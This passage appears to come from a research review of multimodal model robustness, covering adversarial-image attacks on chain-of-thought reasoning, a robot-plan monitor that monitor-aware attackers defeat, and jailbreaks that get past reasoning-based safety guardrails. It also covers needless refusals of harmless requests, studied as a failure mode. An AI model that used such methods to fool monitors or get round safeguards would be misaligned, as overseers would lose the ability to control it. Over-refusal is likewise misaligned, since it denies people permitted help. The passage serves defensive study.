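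Ryan and colleagues also added written captions to a quarter or half of the training examples, so that the text repeated some of what the picture showed. This generally made the models more stable when inputs were damaged. But they report that these models struggled with damaged text, plausibly because they had learned to rely more on text. In a separate test on hateful memes, stability tended to rise with the share of captioned examples, then collapsed when every example had a caption. The content of the training data seems to matter more than its quantity, which fits the benchmark's finding about data size.

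Such tests have since become more common. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) turns similar image damage into a fixed procedure for many multimodal benchmarks. None of the damage tests described here measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which depends largely on its language model's safety training.

### Whether soft prompts are robust

Soft prompts are missing from the table above because they performed badly on clean data, scoring 44.00% and 46.81% on VQAv2. Yet a survey that Chen co-wrote a month after the benchmark reports that prompt tuning, which trains soft prompts, is consistently more robust than fine-tuning.

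In *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2023) cover models that write text about images, models that match images with text, and models that generate images. They distinguish hard prompts (ordinary words, such as instructions or worked examples) from soft prompts. For image-matching models and image generators, they review adversarial attacks, bias and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training). For generators, they also review privacy, such as whether an outsider can tell that a particular picture was in the training data. They spend only one paragraph on such risks in models that write text, the type Chen later red-teamed.

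The survey's claim about robustness is based on one study, *Prompt Tuning for Generative Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They used a different model, OFA, and inserted trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Prompt tuning worked well on VQAv2, where the larger OFA model scored 78.30% with prompts and 80.40% with full fine-tuning. The smaller model scored 74.31% with prompts and 78.00% with full fine-tuning.

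Yang and colleagues also meant something different by robustness, testing models against an adversarial attack rather than blur or typing errors. The attack, which is fairly weak, takes one calculated step against the model's image and text vectors. Prompted models lost less performance under it than fine-tuned ones.

The benchmark paper describes soft prompts as highly robust, but it sensibly strikes out the ratios wherever the clean score was very low. On NLVR², the prompted models scored 49.87% and 51.95% on clean data, no better than guessing, so damage could hardly lower their scores. Captioning was the only task where soft prompts learned enough for a fair comparison. They kept 67.70% and 68.56% of their captioning score under image damage, against 68.40% for full fine-tuning. Soft prompts may well help against a simple attack on OFA but make no difference against snow or blur on CLIP-BART.

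*Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a later comparison of image encoders, found a similar split. The ordinary CLIP encoder gave the best captions under every kind of common damage, but LLaVA without an encoder hardened against attack had no meaningful resistance to stronger adversarial images, even with reworded prompts.

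## Whether step-by-step reasoning protects a model

Rewording the prompt did little to protect LLaVA from adversarial images. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers might protect it better, since a mistake about the picture would then have to persist through several sentences of description. Wang, Han and colleagues, including Chen as third author, tested this idea in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024).

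### The three attacks

The attacker in these tests has the model's weights. If v is the original picture and v′ the altered one, the rule is

max |v′ − v| ≤ ε

which means that no pixel value may change by more than a small fixed amount ε. The attacker can't touch the question. The goal is a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, not harmful content.

Wang and colleagues compared three attacks. In the answer attack, the attacker tries only to make the model choose a wrong option. In the rationale attack, the attacker also tries to make the model's written reasoning, or rationale, differ from what it wrote about the clean picture. In the stop-reasoning attack, the attacker tries to make the model skip the reasoning the prompt asks for and give a wrong option straight away.

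The table gives accuracy on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need common sense about a scene. Wang and colleagues used only questions that each model had first answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning starts at 100%.

| Model | No reasoning, clean picture | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
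| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 61.38% | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 42.65% | 1.45% | 17.97% | 36.84% | 10.53% |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 34.80% | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.21% | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |

Under the answer attack, MiniGPT4-7B got 0.76% of the questions right without reasoning and 16.06% with it. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 0.74% to 36.22%. The stop-reasoning attack removed most of that gain, leaving MiniGPT4-7B at 2.87% and LLaVA at 12.02%. Scores this low are worse than guessing because the attack steers the model away from the right option.

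The choice of questions favours reasoning, since every model starts at 100% accuracy with it and lower without it. It is fairer to compare the share of its clean accuracy that each model kept under attack. MiniGPT4-7B kept about 1% without reasoning and 16% with it, and LLaVA kept less than 1% without it and 36% with it, so reasoning did help both models. It made almost no difference for OpenFlamingo, which kept 10% without it and 11% with it. But on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, OpenFlamingo kept 11% without reasoning and 35% with it.

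Wang and colleagues call the improvement marginal. That seems a little harsh for LLaVA, though even with reasoning it failed nearly two-thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly. They left out commercial models because the attacks require access to a model's weights. Optimised images almost never succeeded on GPT-4V, which suggests that these images might not work on commercial models anyway.

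### Why reasoning helped

When the answer attack succeeded, the rationale usually changed too, even though the attacker had not targeted it. This happened in 100% of successful attacks on MiniGPT4, 97.89% on LLaVA and 84.25% on OpenFlamingo. If a model has just written that a picture shows books, it will probably choose "books", so the attacker has to change that key fact as well as the final choice.

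To check this, Wang and colleagues took 100 samples per model from the rationale attack and sorted them by what had changed in the text. Successful attacks had often changed a fact that the answer depended on. Failed attacks had usually left the text the same or changed only details that didn't matter.

This probably also explains why the rationale attack was weaker than the answer attack on MiniGPT4. The rationale attack tries to change the whole text, most of which is irrelevant to the answer, and the attacker can alter the pixels only by a limited amount.

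The stop-reasoning attack avoids the problem by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning, though MiniGPT4 still wrote it out for 5.35% of the A-OKVQA samples. Wang and colleagues report that defending against the attack by flagging every answer without reasoning causes too many false alarms, because simple pictures don't require reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning shows what went wrong

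The paper also claims that the model's rationale helps explain its mistakes. In one example, the model describes an altered photograph of a panda as a black-and-white photograph of a bison and then answers "bison". In another, it mistakes a bison's horn for a collar and answers "chow", a breed of dog.

These examples are a few selected cases, and they don't show that the text caused the answer. The model produces both the text and the answer from the same altered image, so the alteration could have caused both errors separately. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) raise the same general problem that a hidden factor may influence both the reasoning and the answer.

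In 15.75% of the successful answer attacks on OpenFlamingo, the answer changed but the rationale did not, so the rationale can't explain those errors. A better test would keep the picture fixed, edit the key fact in the rationale, and check whether the answer changes to match.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether models mention the cues that change their answers. They took 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera and added misleading cues, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned it much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way mentioned visual cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or the objects' left-right position.

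An adversarial change is subtler than a thick box, so a model's rationale is even less likely to mention it. At best, the rationale records what the model appeared to detect in the image. That can help someone investigate an error, as long as they don't treat it as the cause.

An attacker can also defeat a check that relies on the text. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a monitor that compares a robot's written plan with its movements. They measured the monitor's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.996 against simple tampering with the plan and 0.493 when the attacker took the monitor into account.

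### Reasoning in newer models

The models in *Stop Reasoning!* reasoned because a prompt told them to or, in LLaVA's case, after extra fine-tuning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the o1 models more time to reason and found that many text attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

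The improvement was clearest where the rules were unambiguous. When attackers asked for harmful content and the policy left room for interpretation, they sometimes found wordings that worked despite the extra reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues also describe a text attack that makes a model reason less, much like the stop-reasoning attack.

Adversarial images were one of the exceptions, where more reasoning helped little. On a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had optimised against Google's Bard, the attack success rate on a version of o1 with vision fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, where they set out to explain why the benefit was so small.

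They hypothesize that reasoning helps more when attacked pictures resemble the model's training data. They compared the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with two hardened versions, which developers had trained partly on attacked pictures. FARE-LLaVA has a lightly hardened image encoder. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training both when its encoder learned to match pictures with text and when the whole model learned to follow instructions about pictures.

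| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning added 6.5 points on attacked pictures for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the hardened ones. McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the hardened models gained significantly, but that depends on their strict threshold of p < 0.01. The ordinary model's gain (p = 0.042) would pass the more common threshold of 0.05, as would the gain of the much larger Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which rose from 13.0% to 18.0%. With only 200 pictures, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is weak evidence that reasoning helps hardened models more.

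Hardening the model helped much more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, the hardened Delta2-LLaVA got 62.0% of the attacked pictures right, while the ordinary model got 44.5% even with reasoning. But hardening also lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

Another of their experiments shows more directly why reasoning may fail. LLaVA-style models described the attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to name the object from the description alone. The ordinary LLaVA described a photograph of a water bird as an abstract representation of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore". Across the set, giving Claude more time to reason did not help when the descriptions came from the ordinary model, because the encoder had already lost the information.

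McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason at length. They forced it to write a set number of reasoning tokens, which would also block a stop-reasoning attack, but not an attack on the answer. Thousands of reasoning tokens improved its accuracy significantly only after they hardened its image encoder. For one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, wrote that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

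Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise found that how the encoder is trained matters most, especially large-scale adversarial training on images and text together. Malik's hardened models also produced much less toxic text when attackers used adversarial images as jailbreaks, so the same defence can help against both kinds of attack.

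Trinh and colleagues' tests of robot models give mixed evidence that reasoning protects a model. Under a strong adversarial attack on the camera image, a model that writes a plan completed 49.8% of its tasks, compared with 18.2% for a model without reasoning. But a third model, which reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, completed none. Under a weaker attack, the model without reasoning completed 83.5% of its tasks, compared with 55.8% for the one that writes a plan.

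The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Trinh and colleagues switched off the written plan in one model, but only tested this under random noise, a form of ordinary damage. The difference was not statistically significant (1.5 percentage points, p = 0.35). The same test under adversarial attack would be more informative.

Reasoning seems to help a model make better use of what its encoder gets right, but it's a poor substitute for a robust encoder. None of these tests covers the strongest multimodal models of late 2026, which may have better encoders and longer reasoning.

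### Safeguards that rely on reasoning

Developers also use reasoning to prevent jailbreaks. They train a model to consider whether a request is safe before answering, hoping it will detect harmful aims behind innocent wording. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which use this approach, had near-perfect refusal rates in ordinary tests.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* that attacks could defeat reasoning-based safeguards in over 90% of cases across five benchmarks. In *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, from the same month, the group found that agents that research a question and write a report may produce harmful reports in response to requests that the model alone refuses.

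Later work suggests that step-by-step reasoning often has little effect on whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight text models, including gpt-oss-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95.

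This alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because many requests are plainly harmful or harmless and need little thought. A more informative test compared each model with its reasoning on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each setting. Reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it didn't reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals in any model. Three of the models tended to comply more when they reasoned, while gpt-oss-20B tended to refuse more.

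Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained such a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer. A reader could easily mistake this text for real deliberation. However, the models are fairly small, and larger ones may make more use of their reasoning.

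*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) had already found something similar in models that don't reason. Safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of their replies, where phrases such as "I cannot" appear. Even a model without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when its reply began with a refusal.

On the project page for *Bag of Tricks*, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that safety checks continue beyond the opening words, so that a model can still refuse later in its reply, and that developers check the reasoning separately before it guides the final answer. Both recommendations seem sensible, but the failure of the robot monitor shows that developers should test such checks against attackers who know about them.

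### Reducing needless refusals

A safeguard can also fail by making a model refuse harmless requests. A model might, for instance, decline to explain how to kill a computer process because of the word "kill". Most of the defences Ri and colleagues tested traded one kind of error for the other. One training method cut the harmful-answer rate of Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% on a deliberately hard set of requests, but raised needless refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%.

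Yu and colleagues adjust refusals with a single trained vector, which is meant to improve this trade-off. For a model with 8 billion weights, the vector has 4,096 numbers, or about one for every two million weights. Because the vector is the same for every request, it has to make the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, rather than simply push all answers towards refusal or compliance.

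With so few numbers to train, the choice of examples matters. Yu and colleagues first filter the data strictly, to remove examples that would give a confusing signal. They then give more weight to difficult examples through what they call a focal mechanism. In the standard version of this idea, the weight is

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct outcome and γ sets how strongly to favour hard cases. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, so the harder example counts 25 times as much.

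Yu and colleagues report a better balance on 9 models, including text-only, multimodal and reasoning models. The method also avoids two drawbacks of corrections that need no training, which slow the model down at each use and often depend on its design. A provider can add or remove the vector without retraining, but so can anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.
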